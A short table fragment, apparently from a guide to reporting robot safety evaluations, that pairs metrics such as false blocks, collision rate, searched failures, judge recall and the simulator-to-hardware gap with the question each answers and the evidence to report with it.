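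| False blocks, delays and unfinished tasks | What does the protection cost? | The same tasks without the check |
| Collision rate in ordinary conditions | How often will this happen in use? | Denominator and 95% upper bound |
| Failures found by searching | Under which conditions is the robot dangerous? | Search method and effort |
| Judge's recall at each severity level | Can readers trust the labels? | Size of the human-checked sample |
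| Difference between simulator and hardware | Do the simulated results carry over? | Accidents that the simulator missed |
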